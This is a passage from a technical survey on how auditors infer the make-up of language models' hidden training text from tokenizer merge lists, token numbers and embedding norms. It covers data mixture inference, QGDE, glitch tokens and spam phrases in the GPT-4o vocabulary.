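Each merge has many rivals, so a full merge list gives an enormous number of inequalities, which in principle constrain the shares tightly.

In practice the inequalities contradict one another, because the investigator's samples are not the developer's text. Hayase and colleagues therefore let each inequality be violated by some amount and look for the shares that minimize the total violation. They attach the allowances for these violations to individual merges and pairs. If the developer's corpus repeated one string thousands of times, the allowance for that merge can account for the repetition without distorting the estimated shares.

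Because the shares appear only in sums, this is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that good software has been able to solve for decades. The full problem is too large to write down, so the researchers start by guessing equal shares, find the inequalities that this guess violates, solve the problem with only those, and repeat until no violations remain. They generally use the first 30,000 merges, and analysing a commercial tokenizer can take up to a day.

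### How accurate mixture inference is

To test the method, Hayase and colleagues trained tokenizers on mixtures they had made themselves, with 100 tokenizers for each type of mixture and 10 GB of text for each tokenizer. They compared it with two simpler approaches. One assigns each token in the vocabulary to the category where it is most common and counts the tokens. The other measures how compactly the tokenizer encodes each kind of text, since a tokenizer built mostly on French should encode French well. They reported squared errors on a logarithmic scale. In percentage points, the typical errors come to roughly:

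| Mixture | Random guess | Better of the two simple methods | Mixture inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 natural languages | 20 | 9 | 0.02 |
| 112 natural languages | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.01 |
| 5 programming languages | 20 | 5 | 0.06 |
| 5 sources (web, books, code, academic papers, Wikipedia) | 20 | 14 | 1.3 |

The order of the merges evidently contains far more information than the list of tokens. The method separates languages almost perfectly and has most trouble telling sources apart, as one would expect. Most common letter pairs occur at different rates in French and Turkish, whereas a novel and an encyclopaedia article in English use mostly the same words.

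An auditor of a commercial model should expect worse results than these, because the samples here came from the same collections as the tokenizer corpora, and the auditor won't have samples matched that closely. In a harder test, the researchers built tokenizers on web pages in ten languages but counted pairs in Wikipedia articles. The typical error rose from about 0.015 percentage points to 1.7, which is still about seven times better than guessing and good enough for many purposes. However, the languages were easy to tell apart, and there is no equivalent test for sources, where the error was already 1.3 points with perfectly matched samples.

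The unit BPE starts from also affects the error. The tokenizers of LLaMA, Gemma and the first Mistral models start from characters rather than bytes. On ten-language mixtures, the error for such tokenizers was about 0.9 points. Hayase and colleagues suggest that the cause is the number of characters in a writing system. A language with thousands of characters spreads its text over many different pairs, so its merges come later in the list and the method has too few of them to use.

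### Estimates for commercial tokenizers

Hayase and colleagues then applied the method to tokenizers whose corpora are secret or only partly documented. They used 116 categories: 111 languages other than English, four kinds of English text, and code. These are their main estimates, as percentages of the tokenizer corpus. English academic text and Wikipedia make up most of the remainder.

| Tokenizer | English web | English books | Code | Other languages |
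|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 83.6 | 15.4 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 27.3 | 6.8 | 62.6 | 3.2 |
| GPT-4o | 20.7 | 7.4 | 32.8 | 39.0 |
| LLaMA | 11.3 | 23.1 | 19.2 | 31.7 |
| Llama 3 (added merges only) | 12.7 | 8.5 | 30.2 | 48.5 |
| Mistral | 30.3 | 21.5 | 25.8 | 16.6 |
| Mistral Nemo | 17.1 | 9.6 | 18.3 | 46.6 |
| GPT-NeoX | 43.7 | 26.3 | 15.2 | 2.7 |
| Claude 1 and 2 | 12.7 | 17.4 | 57.5 | 3.7 |
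| Gemma | 25.7 | 12.8 | 25.9 | 28.4 |

These models are old, but developers have kept using some of their vocabularies. The gpt-oss vocabulary is almost entirely GPT-4o's, so the GPT-4o row is also the best available estimate for gpt-oss. That estimate is about one third code and two fifths non-English text, with French, Russian and Spanish the most common non-English languages at just under 3% each.

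The estimates mostly agree with what developers had disclosed about languages. OpenAI filtered GPT-2's training text to keep only English, and the estimate is 99% English. Meta named twenty languages in LLaMA's Wikipedia data, all written in Latin or Cyrillic script. Those languages and code together account for 95.7% of the LLaMA estimate, while Chinese, Arabic and Hindi are each estimated at 0.0%. Mistral advertised its first models as handling English, French, Italian, German and Spanish, and these five languages have the largest estimated shares.

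The estimates for sources are much harder to believe. Meta reported that 82% of LLaMA's training text came from web crawls and 4.5% from books, whereas the estimate is 11% English web and 23% English books. Hayase and colleagues think Meta may have built the tokenizer on a different mix, with many books because books use more standard vocabulary. That's possible, but the estimate could also be wrong, because the method is less accurate for tokenizers that start from characters, as LLaMA's does, and does worst when the categories are sources. Nobody outside Meta can tell which explanation is right without the tokenizer corpus.

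Books get an estimated share of at least 6.8% in every tokenizer studied, even GPT-2's, for which OpenAI collected only web pages that Reddit users had linked to. OpenAI did find some books in that collection, which could explain the estimate. Another possible explanation is that the solver had only four categories of English, and carefully edited prose such as news articles and essays fitted "books" best.

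Very small estimated shares are probably meaningless. Lojban, an artificial language with very few users, is estimated to make up 0.2% of GPT-4o's tokenizer corpus, about the same share as Norwegian or Slovak. The investigators' sample of Lojban was only 1.5 MB. It seems more likely that some other unusual text in OpenAI's corpus resembled that sample than that OpenAI collected so much Lojban.

### From a token's number to its frequency

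Mixture inference estimates how much of the training text falls into each broad category. An auditor who wants to know how common a particular name or phrase was can get a rough estimate from the token numbers.

Token numbers follow the order of the merges, and the count of the winning pair never rises from one step to the next, so a low number indicates a frequent token. In the thirteen-word corpus, the winning counts were 8, 6, 5 and 3. The relationship has a typical shape because word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank. If tokens followed the law exactly, token 100,000 would be a hundredth as common as token 1,000, and a log-log plot of frequency against token number would be a straight line.

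Tokens scatter widely around that line, partly because later merges use up earlier tokens. In the small corpus, BPE created "th" first, with a count of eight, but then built "the" out of it, so the finished tokenizer produces "th" only twice, both times in "that". The token "the" has a higher number but occurs six times. *LiteToken* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls tokens like "th" "intermediate merge residues" and reports finding them in the vocabularies of widely used tokenizers. For these tokens, a frequency estimated from the number is far too high.

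*Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025), which set out to measure spam in Chinese text, gave a range to account for the scatter. Using a corpus with known frequencies, it fitted one line near the top of the cloud of points and another near the bottom, then assumed that tokens from an unknown corpus would fall between the same lines. On three of the four public corpora tested, the true frequency was within the predicted range at least 96% of the time. On Dolma, a public corpus made for training OLMo, it was within the range only 60 to 69% of the time.

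Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?*, replace the range with a single estimate for each token. Their method, quantile-guided density estimation (QGDE), has four steps:

1. Train BPE tokenizers on known text and record each token's number and its share of the text.
2. Fit a set of straight lines through these points on logarithmic scales. One line has half the points below it, another 70%, another 90%, and so on. The researchers pick lines that pass close to as many points as possible, and find that adding more brings little benefit beyond about fourteen.
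3. For a token in the vocabulary under study, find the share that each line predicts for its number.
4. Average these predictions, giving more weight to those with many known tokens nearby.

The procedure assumes that the cloud of points has much the same shape for every corpus. Zhang and colleagues checked this by comparing tokenizers trained on different text, with a score of 1 for identical clouds. English and French scored 0.99. Using English to predict Japanese or Chinese scored about 0.8, as did using code to predict Wikipedia. They therefore recommend fitting the lines to a mixture of sources. In tests on mixed web, encyclopaedia, code and mathematics text, the average error was 15% with lines fitted to one kind of text and 8% with lines fitted to a mixture.

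QGDE uses only a token's number, so it gives nearly the same estimate to two tokens with neighbouring numbers, even if one is a common word and the other is a leftover fragment like "th". The estimates can be good on average but badly wrong for the token an auditor cares about.

QGDE estimates each category's share of the training text by dividing each token's estimated share among the categories, according to where the token occurs in the known samples. A token found almost entirely in code counts as code, and one that is equally common in every category is split evenly. With four equal categories, this gave errors of about 3% for languages and 5% for sources, compared with 9% and 15% for data mixture inference. This test probably overstates QGDE's accuracy, because splitting shared tokens evenly is correct when the categories are equal, so a released model with an uneven corpus is a better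 test.

### The test on SmolLM

Zhang and colleagues also tried QGDE on the fully open SmolLM models. They took the correct answer to be 87.3% FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages), 11.1% Cosmopedia (textbooks and stories written by a language model) and 1.6% Python-Edu (program code). They fitted QGDE to other text of roughly the same three kinds, as an outsider would have to.

| Method | Error per token | Error per category |
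|---|---|---|
| QGDE | 5.7 to 5.8% | 5.9 to 6.1% |
| One median line in place of several | 13.8 to 20.3% | Not tested |
| Copying the share of the token with the same position in known text | 7.7 to 10.5% | Not tested |
| Data mixture inference | Not applicable | 9.1% |

QGDE did best, and how the researchers blended the known text made hardly any difference. In a second test, on the GPT-NeoX tokenizer and a sample of the public text used for the Pythia models, the error per token was 4.9%.

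The per-token error of 5.7% is probably an error in the logarithm of a token's estimated share of the corpus, not in the share itself. Zhang and colleagues label the Pythia results "mean relative log-ratio error", which means that those percentages are errors in the logarithm. If the SmolLM results use the same measure, the estimate for a token that makes up one part in 100,000 of the corpus would typically be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.9. That is accurate enough to tell a common string from a rare one, but not to tell which of two fairly common strings occurred more often.

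The test also seems to have used the wrong corpus as the correct answer. Hugging Face describes that corpus, a collection of FineWeb-Edu, Cosmopedia and Python-Edu, as the text on which it trained the SmolLM models. According to *SmolLM2* (2025), whose models reuse the tokenizer, the tokenizer was trained on a different mix of 70% FineWeb-Edu, 15% Cosmopedia, 8% mathematical web pages, 5% code and 2% posts from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow. Mathematics, code and forum posts thus made up 15% of the tokenizer corpus, but the corpus used in the test has 1.6% code and no mathematics or forum posts, so a method that recovered the tokenizer corpus perfectly would have scored badly.

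This removes much of the evidence that QGDE beats mixture inference on a real release, though it doesn't show that QGDE is wrong. The comparison shows which method came closer to the make-up of the model's training text, which neither method is designed to estimate. Scoring both against the tokenizer's published recipe would be an easy way to settle the question.

Three of the nine people who wrote the QGDE paper list an affiliation with Alibaba's Qwen team, which makes some of the most widely used open-weight models. The paper nevertheless lists Qwen, along with ChatGPT and DeepSeek, among the models whose training text is unavailable for checking the estimates. The Qwen team could presumably run that check privately, and outsiders would learn more about the method from a published result than from another test on a small public model.

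### Choosing the categories

Mixture inference can't detect a kind of text for which the investigator has no sample. The estimated shares must add up to 100%, so the solver distributes any unexpected text among the categories it has. Hayase and colleagues tested this by leaving out up to 50 of their 112 languages. The errors for the remaining languages grew with the missing share but stayed well below those of random guessing.

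The published estimates for GPT-4o cover 112 languages but not Yoruba, in which gpt-oss scored poorly, so they can't show whether the corpus contained too little Yoruba. An auditor would have to find an adequate sample of Yoruba and run the analysis again. Even then, a share of a few hundredths of a per cent would be hard to distinguish from an error like the one in the Lojban estimate.

QGDE needs no categories to estimate a single token's share, but it does need them to add tokens up into languages or subjects.

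### Vocabularies that developers inherit or assemble by hand

Both methods assume that BPE produced the whole list from a single corpus. Many vocabularies have a more complicated history.

Some developers reuse another model's vocabulary. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) compared Stability AI's StableLM-2 with GPT-4 and found that all 100,256 of GPT-4's tokens have the same numbers in StableLM-2. Mixture inference on StableLM-2 would therefore estimate the make-up of OpenAI's data. Meta copied the first 100,000 merges of Llama 3 from GPT-3.5 and added 27,744 of its own. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) notes that the Allen Institute for AI also based OLMo 2's vocabulary on OpenAI's. OLMo 2's public training corpus therefore can't be used to check estimates made from its vocabulary.

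If an auditor can find where the inherited part of a vocabulary ends, the added part is still usable. Hayase and colleagues analysed only Llama 3's 27,744 new merges and estimated that the text behind them was 48.5% non-English. Meta said only that more than 5% of the model's training text was non-English. Most likely, Meta extended the vocabulary to cover more languages and chose text for that purpose, so the 48.5% is evidence of its plans for the tokenizer but a poor estimate of the model's training mix.

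When the source vocabulary is public, the join between copied and new entries is usually easy to find, because the auditor can compare the strings at each token number in the two lists. Counting shared strings is not enough. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* points out that GPT-4o's vocabulary shares many strings with GPT-4's but has them in a very different order, as one would expect from a fresh run of BPE on another corpus.

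Hand-assembled vocabularies are more awkward. Chinese developers in particular have often started from a Western vocabulary and added what it lacked:

- The first Qwen models used OpenAI's vocabulary for GPT-4 with extra Chinese characters and words, and words from other languages, according to the *Qwen Technical Report* (2023).
- The security company 360 started from the same list for its Zhinao models and also added tokens for runs of two, three, four and eight spaces, as the *360Zhinao Technical Report* (2024) explains.
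- *Skywork* (2023) describes a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens: 32,000 from LLaMA, 8,000 single characters from Google's older BERT model, 25,519 Chinese words, and 17 reserved symbols.
- *Efficient and Effective Text Encoding for Chinese LLaMA and Alpaca* (2023) reports training a separate Chinese vocabulary of 20,000 tokens and merging it into LLaMA's, which brought the total to 49,953.

In a list like the last one, the most common Chinese token in the added part has a higher number than the rarest token in LLaMA's original 32,000, so it looks rare. The number is even less informative for a word that a developer copied from a dictionary, because the word's place in the list may have nothing to do with any corpus. Developers still build vocabularies from separate parts. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a vocabulary whose Chinese part the developers trained separately, with a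 maximum token length of five characters instead of the usual sixteen.

Zhang and colleagues say that QGDE is not meant for vocabularies joined together by hand. By that rule, it would not apply to the first Qwen vocabulary, even if Alibaba published the corpus.

An auditor must undo smaller changes to the merge list before either method will work. Hayase and colleagues removed the first 1,395 merges from Gemma's list, which build runs of line breaks, tabs and spaces, because Google appears to have added them by hand. They also removed redundant merges that a file-conversion program had added to the LLaMA, Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral lists.

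### When the numbers don't follow the merges

Even in a pure BPE vocabulary, some token numbers don't correspond to merges. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) describes three recent tokenizers. Those of Alibaba's Qwen3.8 and MiniMax's M3.1-Flash give the numbers 0 to 255 to the single bytes from which BPE starts. The tokenizer of MiniCPM5-2B, a small Chinese model, gives them 22 to 277 and also has 478 reserved symbols. The bytes' numbers follow a fixed convention and are unrelated to frequency, so Zhang and colleagues drop the first part of each vocabulary.

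A developer can also renumber all the tokens in a vocabulary. *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026) adapts OpenAI's o200k vocabulary to Indian languages and gives the lowest numbers to the most frequent tokens in the developers' own corpus. The renumbering doesn't change how the tokenizer splits text. Anyone who took the new numbers for OpenAI's merge order would mistake patterns in the developers' corpus for patterns in OpenAI's text. The merge list keeps its order, so mixture inference is still possible.

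A developer could also hide the order of the merges, but simply shuffling the list damages the model. When Sawada and Goyal (2025) tried this with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model in *Train It and Forget It*, a measure of how closely its writing resembled human text fell from 0.90 to 0.25. They also found that the model performs almost as well if the tokenizer ignores the merge list and takes the longest matching token each time, working from left to right. A developer could therefore publish an unordered vocabulary, with the tokens renumbered at random and the rows of the embedding table rearranged to match. Users would lose little, and mixture inference and QGDE would have no merge order to use.

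Other ways of building a vocabulary leave different traces. The two best-known alternatives to BPE are Unigram, which starts with a long list of candidate tokens and discards the least useful, and WordPiece, which joins pairs that occur together more often than chance would predict. Zhang and colleagues tested how well the pattern from BPE tokenizers held for each. For French, the similarity score was 0.92 for another BPE tokenizer, 0.86 for Unigram and 0.64 for WordPiece. Data mixture inference requires a record of winning pairs, which Unigram doesn't produce. This restriction matters little to auditors at present, because BPE is still the usual choice. *Incremental BPE Tokenization* (2026) tested its software on the BPE vocabularies of gpt-oss, Llama 4, Qwen3, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemma 3 and Mistral 3, which range from 128,000 to about 262,000 tokens.

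## Vocabulary entries that the model hardly saw in training

The main objection to treating a vocabulary as a record of training is that the tokenizer and the model can be trained on different texts. A developer might build the vocabulary from a rough sample of the web, then heavily filter the text used to train the model. A gambling slogan in the vocabulary shows that the slogan was common in the sample, but the model may never have seen it.

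An under-trained token is one that the model saw rarely or never in training. The weights help identify these tokens. Training changes a token's embedding when the token occurs, so the embedding of a token that never occurred usually looks different from the rest.

Interest in these tokens began in 2023, when Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins reported that GPT-2 and GPT-3 couldn't repeat certain strings, most famously the Reddit username " SolidGoldMagikarp", with a leading space. People called such strings glitch tokens. GPT-4 also failed to repeat " davidjl", writing "jndl" or "JDL" instead. Willison, in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*, suggests that this token came from a Reddit user with 163,477 posts in a forum devoted to counting. That many posts could easily put a username into the vocabulary, and the model would hardly see it in training if the developer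 dropped the posts from the training text.

### What happens to the embedding of an unseen token

Some models, like gpt-oss, have separate embedding tables for input and output. Others use a single table for both (tied embeddings).

Training updates a row in the input table only when its token occurs in the text. It updates every row in the output table at every step, because each prediction trains the model to raise the score of the token that came next and lower all the others. Training therefore lowers an unseen token's score at every step, and the output rows of such tokens end up pointing in much the same direction.

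An unseen token's input row would keep its random starting values if nothing else acted on it. Many developers, however, use weight decay, which multiplies each weight by a number slightly below 1 at every step to stop the weights from growing too large. Updates make up for this loss in the rows of common tokens, but an unseen token's row only shrinks. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, give its norm (the square root of the sum of its squared numbers) after *T* steps as

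$$\|e_T\| = \|e_0\| \prod_{t=1}^{T} (1 - \eta_t \lambda)$$

where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate at step *t*, which sets the size of the updates, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay. With a constant learning rate of 0.0004 and a decay of 0.1, the row loses 0.004% of its norm at each step and halves about every 17,000 steps. After 650,000 steps, about five trillionths of it is left.

Liu and colleagues checked the formula on OLMoE, a model with public training text. They found 251 input rows with norms near zero, and none of the corresponding tokens occurred in a sample of 364 million tokens from the corpus. The rows for tokens that did occur all had norms between 0.11 and 0.60. The sample was less than a ten-thousandth of the tokens the model was trained on, so it doesn't prove that the 251 tokens were absent from the rest. The norms are better evidence, because 250 of them were between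 3.23 and 3.50 trillionths, close to the prediction for a row that was never updated. A single late occurrence would have moved a row's norm far outside that range.

The same researchers surveyed 291 open-weight repositories for tokens that ordinary text can produce but whose input rows have norms below one millionth. They found such tokens in 67 of the 190 models with separate input and output tables and in none of the 101 with tied tables. This fits the explanation, since output updates in a tied model keep every row at a normal size.

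A model with no tiny embedding rows may still have tokens it never saw in training, because some developers don't apply weight decay to embeddings. *OLMoE* (2024) notes that this exemption is common, although OLMoE's own developers did not use it. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) explains that OLMo 2's developers turned off weight decay for embeddings because it made them so small that training became less stable. Without weight decay, an unseen token's row stays near its starting size, so an auditor may need to look at the output table instead.

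### Searching for under-trained tokens

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, used these effects to design a search that an auditor can run on almost any open-weight model. They first convert each token to text and back. If the result is a different token, ordinary text can't produce the original, so they set it aside. They also set aside tokens that contain only part of a character.

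Next they rank the remaining tokens by how under-trained their embeddings look. In a model with separate tables, they use the norm of the input row, smallest first. In a tied model, they average the output rows of tokens that they know to be unused, such as placeholders reserved for future use. They then calculate each token's cosine distance from that average, *u*:

$$1 - \frac{e_i \cdot u}{\|e_i\| \, \|u\|}$$

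The distance is zero for a row that points in exactly the same direction as the average.

Finally, Land and Bartolo test the most suspicious 2% of tokens with three prompts that make a normal token very easy to predict. One describes a device that repeats its input and then gives a long run of identical examples. Another shows an assistant explaining what the string means, and the last repeats the string over and over. They count a token as under-trained if the model gives it a probability below 1% throughout.

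The researchers could check the method on OLMo v1.7 because they had counts of how often each token occurred in its training text. The embedding measures correlated closely with those counts, from tokens that never occurred to the most common ones. When the researchers ran the prompts on all 49,575 testable tokens, 191 failed, and 175 of those were on the 2% shortlist.

Some of their results for other models:

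| Model | Tokens in vocabulary | Tested | Confirmed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 999 | 67 | " RandomRedditor" |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 999 | 200 | " SolidGoldMagikarp" |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 993 | 10 | "FFIRMED" |
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 639 | 20 | " Mediabestanden" |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 556 | "krvldkf" |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,966 | 2,450 | " ForCanBeConvertedToF" |
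| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 3,161 | "ICTOGRAM" |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 800 | " stockfotografie" |
| Command R | 255,029 | 5,012 | 306 | "AddLanguageSpecificText" |
| Command R+ | 255,029 | 5,012 | 75 | "ephritidae" |

Land and Bartolo found under-trained tokens in every model they tested, typically 0.1 to 1% of the vocabulary. The counts partly reflect how capable each model is. Gemma 2B failed on four times as many tokens as Gemma 7B, although the two have the same vocabulary, and Command R likewise did worse than the larger Command R+.

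Recent models still have glitch tokens, but the counts depend heavily on the definition. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten models could repeat every token in their vocabularies, spell it and count its characters. Qwen3.8-27B failed at least one of these tasks on 29,451 of its 248,320 tokens, and failed to repeat 16,884. Many of the 29,451 are probably not under-trained, since a model can miscount the letters of a word that was common in its training data. Embeddings are better evidence about the training text than failed prompts.

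### Why tokens are missing from training

Some of Land and Bartolo's results support the objection that a tokenizer's training text can differ from the model's. The developers of GPT-NeoX trained both the tokenizer and the model on the Pile, a public collection of text, and the model has only 10 confirmed tokens. OLMo v1.7 uses the same tokenizer but learned from other text, and it has about 175. The username " SolidGoldMagikarp" isn't a confirmed token for GPT-2, but it is for GPT-J and Microsoft's Phi-2, which use GPT-2's tokenizer with their own training text.

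A token can be rare even when the tokenizer's and the model's training corpora match, if it is a fragment left over from building longer tokens. For example, " includ" hardly ever occurs once the vocabulary has " include" and " including". Sun and colleagues counted 10,337 such leftovers in OpenAI's o200k tokenizer, or 8% of the 128,856 tokens that contain only basic Latin characters, though the count depends on the thresholds they chose.

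A single document can put a token in a vocabulary. StarCoder2, a model for writing code, has a public tokenizer corpus, so Land and Bartolo could trace some of its strangest tokens. Several long tokens came from one file that illustrated the maximum length of a Java variable name with a run of placeholder Latin. Another file, a list of solutions to a word game sorted by dialect, added "Ostschwizertütsch" (eastern Swiss German). An auditor could learn little about the corpus as a whole from these tokens.

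### The embeddings of gpt-oss

In September 2025, the researcher Lennart Finke used the embeddings of gpt-oss to study OpenAI's training text. About 936 rows of the input embedding matrix had norms of around 2, while the largest norms were over 240. These 936 rows belonged to reserved special tokens, single bytes that rarely appear alone in text, and one strange byte sequence.

Finke attributed the small norms to weight decay, but OpenAI hasn't said whether it used weight decay on the embeddings. The rows could also be close to their starting values, since 2,880 random numbers with a typical size of 0.04 have a norm of about 2. Either way, the 936 tokens look like they never occurred in training. Almost none of them are ordinary strings, so nearly every ordinary string in the vocabulary, including the spam, probably occurred at least once. This wouldn't follow if OpenAI had started from the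 embeddings of an earlier model.

The largest norms were harder to interpret. Among English tokens, words such as " accordingly", " code" and " thereby", which are common in written reasoning, had the largest norms. Finke suggested that OpenAI might have finished training with reinforcement learning on coding problems, but very common words could have large norms for other reasons. Among tokens with characters outside the basic Latin set, Abkhaz words and Chinese phrases from gambling and pornography websites had the largest norms.

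To test whether models knew the Chinese phrases, Finke asked five OpenAI models to translate about fifty of them, four times each. Claude 4, included for comparison, always answered correctly. The larger gpt-oss model got 10 right every time and 26 wrong every time, while GPT-5 got 18 right every time. Both gpt-oss models correctly translated some phrases every time, including one for watching pornographic videos for free.

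Finke concluded that the phrases the models recognised had been in the training text and that the others probably had not. The first conclusion is well supported, because a model receives the whole phrase as one number, without the characters inside it, and so has to learn the meaning from text in which the token occurs. The second is doubtful, because the other phrases also have large input rows, and training would not have enlarged the row of a token that never occurred. More likely, these phrases were in the training text but in places that taught the model little about their meaning, such as long lists of other spam.

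A small row in a model's output table suggests that the token was rare in training. In *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, Miyashita (2026) gave each token in gpt-oss-120b a score that is low when its row is small. The average score was 9.95, but reserved tokens scored about 0.63 and a cluster of Chinese lottery phrases about 0.87. By this measure, the lottery phrases were almost as rare in training as the reserved tokens, which never occurred.

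A rare token can have a large embedding. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports that many of the largest output rows in GPT-2 belong to rare tokens, including glitch tokens. Many of GPT-2's known glitch tokens never occur in OpenWebText, a public recreation of its training text. GPT-2's input and output embeddings are tied, so the cause may be different in gpt-oss. Another possible cause is the optimiser, which calculates the weight updates. Common optimisers scale each update relative to the size of recent ones, so a rare token can get an unusually large update each time it appears.

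Finke's study also shows how an open model can help outsiders examine closed ones. OpenAI used the same text vocabulary for GPT-4o, GPT-5 and gpt-oss, so an investigator can use the open model's embeddings to choose which of the 200,000 tokens to try on a closed model. When Finke asked GPT-5 to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", it output a Malayalam word that apparently means "people". Land and Bartolo had earlier examined open models that used the same vocabulary as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and found strings that those two closed models couldn't handle. The embeddings only help investigators choose what to test, and any conclusion about a closed model has to come from its own outputs.

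### Polluted Chinese tokens

*Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* counts polluted Chinese tokens in the vocabularies of 23 models. The researchers looked at tokens of more than two characters and called a token polluted if its content was "undesirable, uncommon, or useless" by the standards of mainstream Chinese. They sorted the polluted tokens into pornography, gambling, unofficial online games, online video and oddities.

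People labelled the GPT-4o vocabulary by hand. When they weren't sure about a phrase, they searched for it on Google and labelled it as pornography or gambling if at least three of the top five results were. This catches phrases that look innocent, such as the Chinese for "green grass", which is also the name of a pornographic app. For the other vocabularies, the researchers fine-tuned a language model to label each token using the search results for that token.

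| Vocabulary | Polluted tokens | Share of long Chinese tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-5 and gpt-oss | 773 | 46.6% |
| BLOOM | 118 | 1.68% |
| Qwen2 to Qwen3 | 48 | 1.00% |
| GLM-4 | 19 | 0.25% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 17 | 0.17% |
| Llama 3 | 6 | 5.77% |
| Gemma 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.08% |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 0 | 0% |

The result for GPT-4o is hard to dispute, since 678 of its 773 polluted tokens relate to gambling or pornography. The comparison with other models is weaker. DeepSeek's 17 polluted tokens include the Chinese for "sexual disease" and "play game", which are ordinary phrases. Qwen's low count may depend more on which Chinese words Alibaba chose to add than on how clean any corpus was.

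The zero for GPT-4 is also weak evidence that its training data was clean, although the researchers suggest it was. Llama 3's vocabulary, which includes nearly all of GPT-4's, has only about 100 long Chinese tokens. GPT-4's can hardly have more, so there were few tokens in which spam could have appeared.

In the same study, GPT-4o correctly repeated 96% of normal Chinese tokens but only 54% of polluted ones. GPT-4 Turbo, whose older vocabulary splits the same phrases into shorter pieces, repeated all of them. The difficulty therefore comes from the tokens rather than the phrases themselves.

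To estimate how much of a corpus is polluted, the researchers first estimate each token's frequency, *F*, from its number in the vocabulary. They multiply this by the token's length in bytes, *S*, and compare the total for polluted tokens with the total for all Chinese tokens:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{\text{polluted}} F(t)\,S(t)}{\sum_{\text{Chinese}} F(t)\,S(t)}$$

On mC4, a public collection of web pages, this gave an estimate of 3.13%, about one and a half times the true figure of 2.14%. That is close enough to show the rough scale of the problem, but the estimates for individual categories were less reliable.

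The best-known estimate from this work is that pages related to one Japanese pornographic actress make up about 0.5% of GPT-4o's Chinese training text. The researchers used the token number of her Chinese name, 185,946, to estimate that the name makes up 0.000085% of the text. They then divided this by the name's share of the text on web pages that contain it to get the 0.5% figure. As a check, they mixed such pages into the Pile at 0.5% and trained a new tokenizer, which gave the name a similar token number, 181,497.

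This estimate has problems. The formula gives a share of Chinese text, but the Pile is mostly English, so the check doesn't seem to test the same quantity. The researchers also report that the name appears 2.6 times as often as a polite Chinese word for "hello" (token 188,633). Two tokens with such similar numbers should have nearly the same estimated frequency. The name has five characters and the greeting has two, so nearly all of the difference seems to come from the adjustment for length. Most importantly, token numbers reflect the tokenizer corpus, so even a perfect estimate would not give the name's share of GPT-4o's training text.

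### What spam tokens reveal about filtering

A spam token in a vocabulary shows that the developer didn't remove the phrase from the tokenizer corpus. If the token's input row clearly changed during training, the phrase was probably in the model's training text too. If the model can explain the phrase, the training text included it in an informative context. None of this shows how much spam was in the training text.

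GPT-4o's poor performance on these tokens is modest evidence that OpenAI removed some of the spam before training the model. In the tokenizer corpus, the actress's name was probably about as common as the polite "hello". If spam phrases had been that common in the training text too, GPT-4o would probably have learned to repeat more of them than the roughly half it managed. The researchers offer another explanation, that the phrases were common in pretraining but absent from later stages, and outsiders can't tell which is right without the training data.

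Spam can also get past a reasonable filter. The researchers found a page in mC4 from a Chinese news site that was mostly normal text but repeated a gambling phrase 67 times at the top and bottom. A filter that judges whole pages might well keep it. Finke found that the phrases the models recognised tended to have more search results on GitHub. Some of those results were lists of phrases for moderators to block, so a model could have learned a pornographic phrase from a list meant to filter it out.

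An auditor can't learn the developer's intentions from the weights either. Miyashita lists four possible reasons for offensive vocabulary in a model: the developer wanted the material, knew about it but didn't prioritize removing it, failed to notice it, or didn't consider it offensive. OpenAI's description of its filtering doesn't mention spam, so a few surviving gambling slogans don't contradict it.

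## Testing whether a particular text or dataset was used

Membership inference tries to determine whether a developer trained on a particular candidate, such as a passage, a book or a whole website. The investigator calculates a score that should be higher if the developer used the candidate. A publisher who suspects that a developer trained on its archive needs this kind of specific test. A gambling slogan in a model's vocabulary could have come from any of thousands of websites, and even a perfect estimate that 7% of the training text was books would not show which books were used.

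An investigator can test either the tokenizer or the weights for evidence that a text was used. If a model inherited its vocabulary from an earlier model, as gpt-oss did, only a test of the weights can show that the model itself learned from the text.

### Measuring how well a test works

Researchers evaluate a test on candidates that they already know were in the training data (members) or were not (non-members). They choose a threshold and classify every candidate that scores above it as a member. The true-positive rate is the share of members that score above the threshold, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that do. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

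The AUC (area under the curve) summarizes a test's performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. But an auditor who accuses a developer of using a book can tolerate very few false alarms, and a test with a good AUC may still catch few members at a strict threshold. Researchers therefore often also report the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1%.

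### Comparing a vocabulary with shadow tokenizers

If a website repeats an unusual username often enough, BPE may turn the username into a token. The token is then evidence that the developer used the website, provided that other sites wouldn't have put it there anyway. To find out which tokens depend on a particular site, Tong and colleagues train shadow tokenizers, which are tokenizers that the investigator builds on known text for comparison with the one under study. Their most accurate test, vocabulary overlap, has four steps:

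1. Train some shadow tokenizers on text that includes the site and others on text that leaves it out.
2. Discard every token that appears in both groups, since it doesn't depend on the site.
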